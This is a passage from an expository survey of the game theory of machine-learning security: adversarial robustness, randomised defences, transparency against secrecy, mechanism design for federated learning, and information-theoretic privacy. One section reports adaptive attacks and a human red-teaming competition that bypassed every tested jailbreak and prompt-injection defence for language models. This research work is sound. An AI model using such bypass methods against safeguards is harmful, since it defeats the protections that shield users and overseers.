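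Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% in the leaderboard's standard test but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. Bunzel (2026) still reports the higher figure in *VanillaBench*. A third model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added an attack prepared on a related model.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels rather than the models. The 2024 study extrapolated from many training runs and concluded that accuracy would level off below 100% however much computing power went into training. People also misclassified many of the altered images that fooled the study's best model. In those cases, eight brightness steps were apparently enough to change what the picture showed, so the original label may no longer have been correct.

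Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 for models meant to resist changes of up to eight steps, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet for models meant to resist changes of up to four.

Part of the reason is that robust models have to ignore weak clues (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*). Suppose a pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Together with thousands of other faint differences, this helps a model tell cats from dogs. But an attacker who can change every pixel by eight steps, or about 0.03, can reverse all these differences at once.

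### Who moves first

Suppose a company has two defences and knows of two attacks. Its model is right 80% of the time if the defence fits the attack, and 20% of the time if it doesn't:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Defence B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the company publishes which defence it uses, the attacker picks the other attack and accuracy is 0.2. If the attacker had to commit first, the company would pick the defence that fits, and accuracy would be 0.8. A game in which one player commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. Adversarial training is one too, because the trainer fixes the parameters and the attacker then looks for the change that does the most damage to that model.

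If both players choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. If the company instead flips a coin to choose, its average accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 against either attack. If the attacker also flips a coin, the company's average accuracy is 0.5 whatever the company chooses. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

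The company loses nothing by announcing that it flips a coin, as long as the attacker can't see how the coin lands. This is an example of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which covers all zero-sum games with finitely many choices. In these games, if players may randomise and keep the outcome secret, it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first.

The accuracy of 0.5 is an average for a single attempt. If the company flips the coin again for each input and the attacker can try three times, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

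Now suppose someone invents a third attack that holds both defences to 0.3. The attacker will always use it against the coin flip, and accuracy will fall to 0.3. No other mixture of the two defences does better. The earlier figure of 0.5 was correct for the two attacks in the table, but the company could not have learned from the table that a third existed.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences and found that adversarial examples designed to defeat several of them at once often succeeded. Combining the defences added little protection. The tested systems used their defences together instead of picking one at random, but a random choice is no better if the same altered image defeats every option.

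The allowed set in adversarial training corresponds to the columns of the table. It contains an enormous number of changes but excludes putting a sticker on a road sign.

### Choosing a classifier at random

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues applied the same reasoning to classifiers. They showed that their version of the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and concluded that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. They proposed keeping several classifiers and drawing one at random for each input. Unlike randomized smoothing, their method uses a single draw and takes no vote.

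Whether a mixture helps depends on how the classifiers' weaknesses overlap. Suppose an attacker can fool classifier 1 on 40 of 100 images and classifier 2 on 50, with 30 images in common. The defender picks either classifier with equal probability. If each of those 30 images must be changed differently to fool each classifier, the attacker has to guess which one is in use. The attack then succeeds half the time on each of the 60 images where at least one classifier can be fooled. This gives 30 errors on average, fewer than either classifier would make alone.

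But if the same change fools both classifiers on the 30 shared images, the attacker always succeeds on those. The other 30 vulnerable images add 15 errors on average, for a total of 45. The defender would have done better to use classifier 1 every time. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that each added classifier may bring new weaknesses, and choose the probabilities to limit that risk. They also build their second classifier so that good attacks on the first don't work on it.

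Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, objected that earlier analyses usually let only one side randomise. They proved that when both sides can, the best result the defender can guarantee equals the best the attacker can guarantee, so approximate equilibria always exist. They also published algorithms that train a mixture of classifiers to approximate this value. The theorem extends von Neumann's result to this game, but the defender must still correctly specify which changes the attacker can make to an input.

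Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) raise a more practical objection to random noise inside a network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they argue that such defences often seem robust mainly because the noise makes gradients hard for standard attacks to follow. Harmful changes to the input still exist, and an attack designed for the defence can find them. Researchers had begun to rely on a list of five warning signs to rule this out, but Popovic and colleagues found that the list misses some cases.

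### What secrecy is worth

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much a defender loses by revealing whether its model has a defence. The attacker can neither inspect nor query the target, so it prepares adversarial examples on its own model, called a surrogate, in the hope that they will also fool the target. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, the attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended.

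This table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the target misclassified under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender's choice is public, the defender should use a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender should use an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the attacker an ordinary surrogate 5.3% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07%, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

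Making the defense public hurt the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the difference was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. However, their transparent defender must commit to one model, while their secretive defender may randomise. If the defender announced that it used an ordinary model 21.5% of the time but kept each draw secret, attacks built on either surrogate would cause a 36.07% error rate, so the defender would lose nothing by the announcement. The small loss that Fenaux and colleagues measured therefore comes from giving up randomisation.

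A much more important result of theirs is that these attacks do more damage to defended models when the surrogate is defended too. Earlier tests had used only ordinary surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 points, but the best attack with a defended one raised it by 17.2. Defenders who relied on the earlier tests had assumed an attacker who didn't adapt to them, and underestimated the damage almost fourfold.

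### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that the designer moves first and the attacker second. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. Designers who follow his principle assume that the attacker will study the published method and that only a short random secret will stay hidden.

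The company with two defences can follow the same principle by disclosing that it chooses between them with a coin flip and keeping the outcome secret. But the outcome is a one-bit key, which the attacker guesses correctly half the time, whereas a modern cipher key has at least 128 bits and is practically impossible to guess. A wrong guess at a cipher key also reveals nothing useful, while an attack meant for one classifier may work on the other too. To match a cipher's security, a defender would need an enormous number of models with no weakness in common, and nobody knows how to build them.

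Keeping the method secret may still slow an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues argue that companies usually guard their models' parameters and can limit the number of queries, so attackers often know much less than researchers assume. But a company that relies on secrecy must maintain it for as long as it uses the model, and replacing a model takes far longer than replacing a key.

### Tests in which the attacker moves second

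An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Testing a defence this way follows Kerckhoffs's order of moves. Three research groups have tested many published defences with such attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences for image classifiers from a single machine learning conference. It assumed an attacker who knew the model and the probabilities of any random choices the defence made, but not their outcomes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined newer defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences for language models against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker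 hides in a web page or other text that the model reads.

| Study | Defences tested | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12, most with success rates above 90% |

The two defenses from 2018 that survived attack were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy, and a variant kept only 15%.

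The counts from the three studies show that the designers' own tests were a poor guide to how well their defences worked. Designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 language model defences. One of these defences, Meta SecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The counts don't show what share of all defences would fail, because none of the studies took a random sample.

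Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 of the defences they tested, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. This makes it hard to know when to stop testing a defence, since a single successful attack breaks it and one may still exist after any number have failed.

MELON, one of the 12 defences, also gives an idea of how much it helps to keep a method secret. It runs the language model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about this design and 95% when they knew all of it.

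Nasr and colleagues attribute many of the failures to training against a fixed collection of attacks. In adversarial training, the attack adapts to the model at every step. Self-play applies this to language models. One copy of a model writes attacks, another learns to resist them, and each improves in response to the other. At equilibrium, no attack available to the first copy would do better than those the second had already learned to handle. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and people may think of attacks that the first copy never tries. Nobody has a set of allowed changes for text as simple as the limit of eight steps per colour value for images.

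DataSentinel's designers trained this prompt-injection detector with a min-max objective to prepare it for adaptive attackers, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time. The detector only screens inputs, so its failure doesn't show that a language model trained through self-play would fail too.

### Attackers who use simple means

All these tests assume a capable attacker who studies the defence and has plenty of computing power. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object that the attackers companies see mostly guess, follow rules of thumb or bypass the model.

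One of the researchers' examples is a spammer on Facebook. Facebook's defence has many parts, unlike the single classifier that research papers often imagine, which answers every query immediately. The spammer may not find out whether, when or why the defence acted, which makes it hard to improve an attack step by step. The researchers also examined a security company's detector for phishing pages and found no evidence of adversarial examples. The head of AI at the security company Sophos explained that criminals' main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common feature, not optimising an adversarial example.

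Researchers have had other priorities. Of 88 papers on attacks or defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% focused on images.

If attacks are rare, a robust model can do more harm than good. Raff and colleagues compare the number of mistakes with and without robust training. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, an ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs and fails on every attack, and robust training lowers accuracy by z. They assume that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, robust training pays only if

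z < pA

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

That assumption favours robust training, because real robust models do much worse under attack. Let R be the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs. The condition then becomes

(1 − p)z < pR

In Bunzel's comparison, the average robust CIFAR-10 model is 7.6 points less accurate on normal images and classifies 53% of attacked ones correctly. At those rates, robust training reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than about 12% of all inputs, which few businesses face. But a successful attack can cost more than an ordinary mistake. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may still repay it, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.14%.

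The figures also assume that the number of attacks stays the same whichever model the company uses. Criminals may ignore adversarial examples only because simpler methods still work, and may start using adversarial examples once a company blocks those methods. The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues ends in 2022, and a company can't count attacks it failed to notice.

In a zero-sum game, preparing for a perfect opponent is at least safe. If the company flips its coin and the attacker chooses badly between the two original attacks, accuracy is still 0.5. However, the company could have done better against an attacker with predictable habits.

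In other games, assuming a perfect opponent can backfire. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who places decoys in a computer network. The game is not zero-sum, because the two sides value the machines differently. The attacker picks target j with probability proportional to e^(λU_j), where U_j is the attacker's expected gain from that target. If two targets are worth 3 and 2 and λ = 1, the attacker picks the better one 73% of the time. With a very large λ, the attacker almost always picks the better one.

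Planning for these imperfect attackers improved the defender's results by 46% to 175% compared with the classical Stackelberg solution. Most of the gain arose because the classical solution assumes that an attacker choosing among equally attractive targets picks the one that suits the defender best, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The simulation involved no machine learning, but it shows that assuming perfect rationality can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

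Simple methods can be the strongest attack available against language models. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by trial and error, using ordinary language. In the scenarios where the researchers compared the two approaches, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

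## Mechanism design: paying participants to be honest

A company that trains a model together with its competitors usually wants the model to work, because it plans to use the result. It may still withhold data or send misleading updates if it gains more that way than by being honest. Such a company is a rational participant. Unlike the attacker in a zero-sum game, it may behave differently if the rewards change. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants choose to do what the designer wants.

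### Honesty and willingness to join

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest behaviour is each participant's best choice. In the strongest version, honesty is best whatever the others do. A weaker version requires only that honesty is best when everyone else is honest, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium. A mechanism is individually rational if nobody expects to do worse by joining than by staying out.

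Suppose a server needs one of three clients, whose costs of taking part are 3, 5 and 8. If it pays the cheapest client whatever that client claims, the client can claim 4.90 instead of 3 and still be chosen. *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies this flaw in an earlier payment scheme and proposes paying each chosen client the highest cost it could have claimed and still been chosen. The cheapest client then gets 5 for any claim below 5 and isn't chosen if it claims more, so it has no reason to lie.

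The server now pays 2 more than the client's true cost. If the server needs a particular client, there is no highest acceptable claim, so the payment is unlimited. Wei and colleagues show that suitable settings of their mechanism avoid this problem.

### Free-riding

A free rider takes the shared model without contributing data. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes several ways to hide this. The client can return the server's model with a little noise added, or subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as its own gradient. Training usually still converges, but the model is worse.

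Free-riding can happen even when everyone would benefit from more data. Suppose a model trained on S samples has accuracy 1 − 1/(S + 1), and a firm values 0.01 percentage points of accuracy at the cost of gathering one sample. A firm on its own gathers 99 samples and gets 99% accuracy. If ten such firms share all their data, they still gather only 99 samples between them, because a hundredth isn't worth its cost to any single firm. The group would do best with 315, because all ten firms benefit from each sample.

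Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, show that naive sharing can cause so much free-riding that the benefits of sharing disappear. To prevent this without payments, they propose accuracy shaping, in which each participant receives a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributed.

In the example, the server could give a firm that contributes 99 samples only the 99% model it could have trained alone, then add slightly more than 0.01 points of accuracy for each further sample. Each extra sample is then worth contributing until the firm's model is as good as the joint one, at about 194 samples per firm. The total of 1,940 is far above 315, but each firm ends up barely better off than if it had trained alone. Accuracy shaping aims to maximise data rather than the participants' welfare.

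The server must also be able to withhold the good model. In ordinary federated learning, it sends the current model to every participant in each round, so a free rider could keep the final model. Sending weaker versions to some clients during training would conflict with the checks that protect secure aggregation, which require all clients to have the same parameters.

### Competitors who sabotage each other

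Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that want a good model for themselves and bad models for their rivals. In the simplest version, N firms each have some data and want to estimate an average. Firm i's reward is

(average squared error of the other firms) − λ_i · (its own squared error)

where λ_i says how much it cares about its own accuracy. Each firm sends a message m_i to the server, which publishes the average m̄. A firm can add noise to its message and later subtract that noise from the published average, so sabotage costs it nothing. As long as the others pay any attention to the average, more noise is always better for the saboteur. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all the manipulations stay finite.

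They therefore charge each firm for its distance from the average and share out the proceeds among the others. Firm i pays

C‖m_i − m̄‖² − (C/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ‖m_j − m̄‖²

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium if C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/15 for five firms. Suppose one of the five adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its message. A fifth of the noise reaches the average, which raises both the other firms' squared error and the saboteur's reward by 100/25 = 4. The saboteur's message is now four fifths of the noise away from the average, which adds 64 to its squared distance. Each of the other messages is one fifth away, which adds 4. With C = 0.1, the saboteur pays an extra 6.4 and gets back 0.4, so its net payment rises by 6, which is more than the 4 it gains in reward.

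When everyone is honest, the expected payment is zero and the estimate is as good as with full cooperation. Byzantine-robust averaging has weaker guarantees, which leave an error that depends on the share of attackers. Dorner and colleagues avoid that error by assuming that clients respond to incentives and therefore don't attack.

They also propose a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the answers it sends to suspicious firms. In a later revision, they report that the theorem for this version was missing an assumption. They discovered this while using a language model to help translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A firm that relies only on its own data loses nothing when the server's answer is noisy, so it can sabotage the others without limit. The corrected theorem requires every firm to make at least some use of the joint estimate.

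When training takes many rounds, the server charges the penalty in each round. The proof covers firms that add random noise at levels they fix in advance, but not a firm that pushes the model in a chosen direction, as someone planting a backdoor would.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues trained a network on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, treating each writer as a client. A third of the clients added noise, and their reward was the final model's test loss minus their penalties. Without penalties, adding noise increased their reward. When the penalty weight C was large enough, they did best by adding almost no noise. A sentiment classifier for tweets gave similar results. Replacing the average with the median did not remove the incentive to add noise, because these clients could do as much damage as before by adding more.

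Honest writers still paid something, because their handwriting differed. At C = 0.0002, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 over all of training, while the strongest sabotage raised the loss by 0.042. But a few unlucky participants can pay much more. Someone who expects their data to be unusual may refuse to join, even though a model often needs unusual data most. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend their mechanism only for firms with similar data, not for individuals.

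### Clients with different data

Clients may have reason to send false updates even if they don't compete. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients who must agree on a single number x. Their losses are x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. Honest training minimises the average loss and settles at x = 1.25. If client 1 triples its gradients, training settles at about 0.94. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

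Their remedy charges each client for the length of its update:

C(‖m_i‖² − average of ‖m_j‖² over the other clients)

The payments again add up to zero. If everyone else is honest, a client can gain at most a small amount by exaggerating or adding noise. In tests on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's text, the payments removed the benefit of exaggeration. Each test had three clients, only one of which misreported.

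The rule can charge an honest client for having different data from the others. At x = 1.25, the honest gradients are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5, so client 3 pays about 17C in that round. The rule also pays a client that sends only zeros. The proof excludes this case by assuming that clients never shrink their updates, but a free rider would shrink them.

Differences between clients also affect who wants to join. Zhang, Wei and Berry found in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) that clients with unusual data and relatively many samples have the most reason to leave or tamper. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu compare two ways of paying clients in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026). They count a mechanism as individually rational only if clients do at least as well under it as they would by training alone.

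One way to reward clients is to use the Shapley value, which credits each client with the value it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the clients could have joined. This rewards contributions fairly, but it encourages clients to gather too much data, because the average includes small groups, where each extra sample is worth more. It can also leave a client worse off than if it had trained alone, even when everyone's data help everyone else.

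The other, the Externality mechanism, reimburses clients for their data and charges them according to how much they benefit. It maximises total welfare and makes joining worthwhile as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. However, its rewards are less fair, and in one simulation with three clients, one received 39% more than its Shapley share and another 20% less. Alkarmi and colleagues computed the equilibrium directly and leave open how real clients would reach it.

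More clients do not always make a better model. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive a formula for the error of linear models. If K clients have equal amounts of data, it reduces to

e/K + (1 − 1/K)σ²

where e is a client's error when it trains alone and σ² measures how much the clients' data differ. With e = 4 and σ² = 1, ten clients reduce the error to 1.3. With σ² = 6, they raise it to 5.8, and paying more clients to join would make the model worse. Li and colleagues propose letting some clients buy the finished model, and using that money to pay those whose participation helps.

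Dorner et al., Chakarov et al. and Alkarmi et al. tested their mechanisms in simulations, and Li et al. used a hardware prototype. None of the four studies reports a deployment in which participants paid or received real money.

### Gaming a published rule

People also respond strategically to a finished model. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 60, and an applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points before the effort outweighs the value of the loan. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will pass. If it raises the threshold to 70, only people with true scores of 60 or more will pass, but those between 60 and 70 must put effort into inflating their scores.

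No threshold can reliably select applicants by their true scores if some can afford to add 20 points and others only 5. At a threshold of 70, a wealthy applicant with a true score of 50 can reach 70 and get the loan, while a poorer applicant with a true score of 64 can reach only 69 and is rejected.

Hardt and colleagues named this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015). In their Stackelberg game, a Jury first publishes a classifier, and a Contestant then changes its own features at some cost. Unlike someone who makes adversarial examples, the Contestant doesn't care whether the classifier is wrong, so qualified applicants alter their features too.

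Finding a good rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, computing a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the correct label for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

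### Lying to a differentially private algorithm

Differential privacy gives people less reason to lie, as McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), discovered. Let D be the dataset with a participant's honest report and D′ the same dataset with a lie in its place. If M is ε-differentially private and u is any non-negative measure of how much the participant likes the output, then

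E[u(M(D))] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[u(M(D′))]

This is the inequality that PixelDP applies to a classifier's average scores, with a participant's utility in place of the score. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) uses a version of it as the definition of differential privacy. If honesty gives the participant an expected utility of 10 and ε = 0.1, no lie can give more than 11.05, whatever the other participants report. In some settings, ε can shrink towards zero as the number of participants grows. *CIS 700 Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, calls this asymptotic truthfulness.

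The guarantee is much weaker at the values of ε common in machine learning. At ε = 2, a lie could multiply someone's utility by 7.4, and at ε = 8 by almost 3,000.

A small ε also means that telling the truth can't be much better than lying, because the inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. Someone with even a slight reason to lie, such as embarrassment, may do so. One solution is to occasionally run a different procedure that leaves liars worse off. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010), by Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, constructs a mechanism that makes honesty fully optimal when each participant's preferences depend only on their own information.

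Differential privacy may also make free-riding worse. If the definition covers adding or removing a record, contributing one can hardly improve the model for the contributor. Anyone who finds contributing even slightly burdensome would do better to use the model without contributing.

### Participants whom payments do not deter

Penalties work only if the designer knows roughly what cheating is worth to participants. If sabotage is worth 10 to a firm and the expected penalty is 12, the firm stays honest, but an attacker who values the same sabotage at 1,000 will cheat anyway. Raising C a hundredfold would deter this attacker too, but it would also increase the amounts that honest clients pay or receive by chance a hundredfold.

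The server must also be able to collect the money. A client with a false identity can disappear without paying. Requiring a deposit would prevent this, but might exclude small hospitals or individuals who can't afford one.

Collusion can make honest participants pay the attackers. Suppose three of five firms agree to send 10 while the two honest firms send 0. The average is 6, so the colluders are closer to it than the honest firms are. Under Dorner and colleagues' rule, each honest firm pays 15C and each colluder receives 10C. Dorner and colleagues expect their mechanism to resist small coalitions, but acknowledge that a group large enough to move the average would reduce its own penalties. A single attacker could do the same with three fake identities (Sybils).

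Sybils can also exploit contribution scores. Suppose two firms have essentially the same data, and either dataset alone would produce a model worth 12, so having both adds nothing. The Shapley value gives each firm 6. If one firm opens a second account and uploads a copy of its data, the three interchangeable accounts get 4 each, and that firm receives 8 without improving the model. A server that paid by the number of samples would be even easier to cheat, since a client could copy its data without opening another account.

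Detecting copies requires comparing the clients' data or updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. The penalty for being far from the average has the same problem. A charge based only on an update's length might work with secure aggregation, because a client can prove facts about that length without revealing the update.

### Rational participants in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied protocols whose participants are rational. Halpern and Teague's *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004) assumes that each participant wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it.

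Suppose three people each hold a share of a secret, and recovering it takes all three shares. In an ordinary protocol, they all send their shares to one another. But a person who stays silent still receives the other two shares and learns the secret alone. All three reason this way, so nobody sends anything, and the protocol fails although none of them is malicious. Ordinary secret sharing can tolerate some malicious participants, but only if enough of the others follow the rules regardless of their interests.

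Repeating the exchange a fixed number of times doesn't help. In the last round, nobody has any future cooperation to lose, so everyone stays silent. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that no mechanism with a fixed running time works under their assumptions, but that randomised ones can. They also claimed that the problem has no solution for two people. Gordon and Katz (2006) disproved this claim with a two-person protocol in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*.

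Randomness helps by hiding which round reveals the secret. Suppose a dealer hands out new shares in each round, and those shares reveal the real secret only with probability p. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a round is real, and everyone stops for good if someone withholds a share. If the secret is worth 10 to a participant when everyone learns it and 12 when that participant alone learns it, withholding a share is worth 12p on average, so sending it is better as long as p is below 10/12. But if learning the secret alone is worth 1,000, p must be below 1%, and the protocol takes more than 100 rounds on average.

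The designer therefore has to know what the participants want, just as with penalties for sabotage. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that this is unavoidable with two parties, but that with more than two, a single mechanism can work for a wide range of preferences. Kol and Naor found a subtler weakness in earlier cryptographic solutions. These all had an upper limit on their running time, so the argument that starts from the last round applied to them in principle, even though the limit was enormous. Kol and Naor designed protocols without such a limit.

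All of these protocols assume that each participant wants to learn the secret. In the example with three people, someone who prefers that nobody learn it can stay silent in the first round. The others then stop, as the rules require, and nobody learns the secret unless that round was real.

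## Information theory: leakage bounds and error-correcting codes

A payment deters an attacker only if the designer knows what the attacker wants. Information theory requires no such knowledge, because it measures how much a message reveals about a secret, regardless of who reads it or how much computing power they have. But its theorems depend on probabilities, such as how likely each value of the secret is.

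### Measuring leakage

The entropy of a secret X, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), measures in bits how uncertain the secret is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a number with N equally likely values has log₂ N bits. The mutual information between X and a message Y is the average amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a committee member is equally likely to vote yes or no, and publishes their true vote with probability 3/4 and the opposite vote otherwise. Seeing the published vote reduces a reader's uncertainty about the true vote from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the published vote leaks 0.19 bits.

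Fano's inequality turns leakage into a limit on guessing. If the secret has N equally likely values, nobody who sees Y can guess it with a probability higher than

(I(X; Y) + 1) / log₂ N

For a six-digit PIN, log₂ N is about 19.9, so a message that leaks one bit allows a success rate of at most 10%. This is far above the one-in-a-million chance of guessing the PIN without the message because mutual information is an average. A program that publishes whether the PIN is odd leaks one bit and raises the chance of guessing it to two in a million. A program that publishes the whole PIN 5% of the time, and otherwise nothing, also leaks one bit on average, but raises the chance to about 5%.

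The average can hide harm to individuals in the same way. Suppose a system holds the records of a million people, each with 1,000 bits of private information, and publishes one record at random. It leaks an average of 0.001 bits per person, but it reveals all 1,000 bits about one person.

Differential privacy can also allow this if δ is too large. Changing Alice's record affects the output only if the system picks her, which happens with probability one in a million, so the system satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. δ must therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Google used a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ for its keyboard models. A system that exposed each of 35.5 million phone users with that probability would expose someone about once in 280 runs.

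### Noise set by simulation

Differential privacy sets the amount of noise by the worst-case change in the output, which nobody can usefully bound for a neural network's trained parameters. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) proposed measuring how much the output varies instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of what can be learned from examples.

Their definition assumes that the data come from a stated distribution. The attacker knows the distribution and the algorithm, sees the output, and tries to infer something about the data, such as a person's age to within a year. If the attacker's best chance of success is p₀ without the output and p with it, then

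p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I

Here I is the leakage in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a secret with equally likely values, the bound is an exact form of Fano's inequality. If a record has 100 equally likely values and the output leaks one nat, the attacker's chance of identifying the value rises from 1% to at most 36%. If there are 50 such records, drawn independently, and the algorithm treats them all alike, the chance for any one record is at most 6%, because the records share the one nat of leakage.

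To keep the leakage below a budget of B nats, the developer does the following:

1. Draw a dataset from the distribution, run the algorithm on it and record the output.
2. Repeat this many times and measure the variance of the outputs, s².
3. Run the algorithm on the real data and add Gaussian noise with variance s²/(2B).

If an average varies with a standard deviation of 2 and B is 1/8, the noise needs a standard deviation of 4. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the data include Alice can then guess correctly at most about 75% of the time.

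An output with many numbers needs more noise in the directions where it varies more. If two independent numbers have standard deviations of 3 and 1, a budget of half a nat requires noise variances of 12 and 4. Giving both the same noise would require variances of 10 each, or 20 in total instead of 16. In a model with thousands of parameters that mostly vary together, matching the noise to the variation can greatly reduce the total noise.

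Xiao and Devadas tested this on the average of a random half of 60,000 small photographs. For a budget of one nat, the noise had an average length of 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a worst-case analysis based on differential privacy. They also trained a small network on half of a collection of handwritten digits, and noise for the same budget lowered its accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%.

However, one nat is a large budget. Revealing with certainty whether a sample includes Alice takes only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the general bound does not protect any particular person. If the sampling is independent, the leakages about all individuals add up to at most one nat. Almost nothing leaks about most people, but one person's membership could still be fully revealed. Limiting every membership guess to 51% success would require a budget of about 0.0002 nats and about 70 times more noise. The comparison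 with differential privacy remains fair because both kinds of noise would grow, but the network's 93.5% accuracy applies only to the one-nat budget.

### The distribution and the pool

The distribution of real data is rarely known, so Xiao and Devadas start from a fixed pool of records and run the algorithm on a random half of it. The developer can simulate this exactly, but the guarantee covers only which records the algorithm drew from the pool. It assumes the attacker may already know the pool.

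Suppose the pool contains the five committee members' votes and all five are "yes". Every sample then gives the same result, so the noise computed by simulation is zero, and the published result reveals every member's vote to anyone who knows who is on the committee. The sampling guarantee still holds, because the result doesn't reveal which votes were in the sample.

Differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows every record but one. For PAC privacy, extra knowledge changes both the attacker's chance of success before seeing the output and how much the output leaks, so the developer has to recalculate the guarantee.

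### Answering many queries

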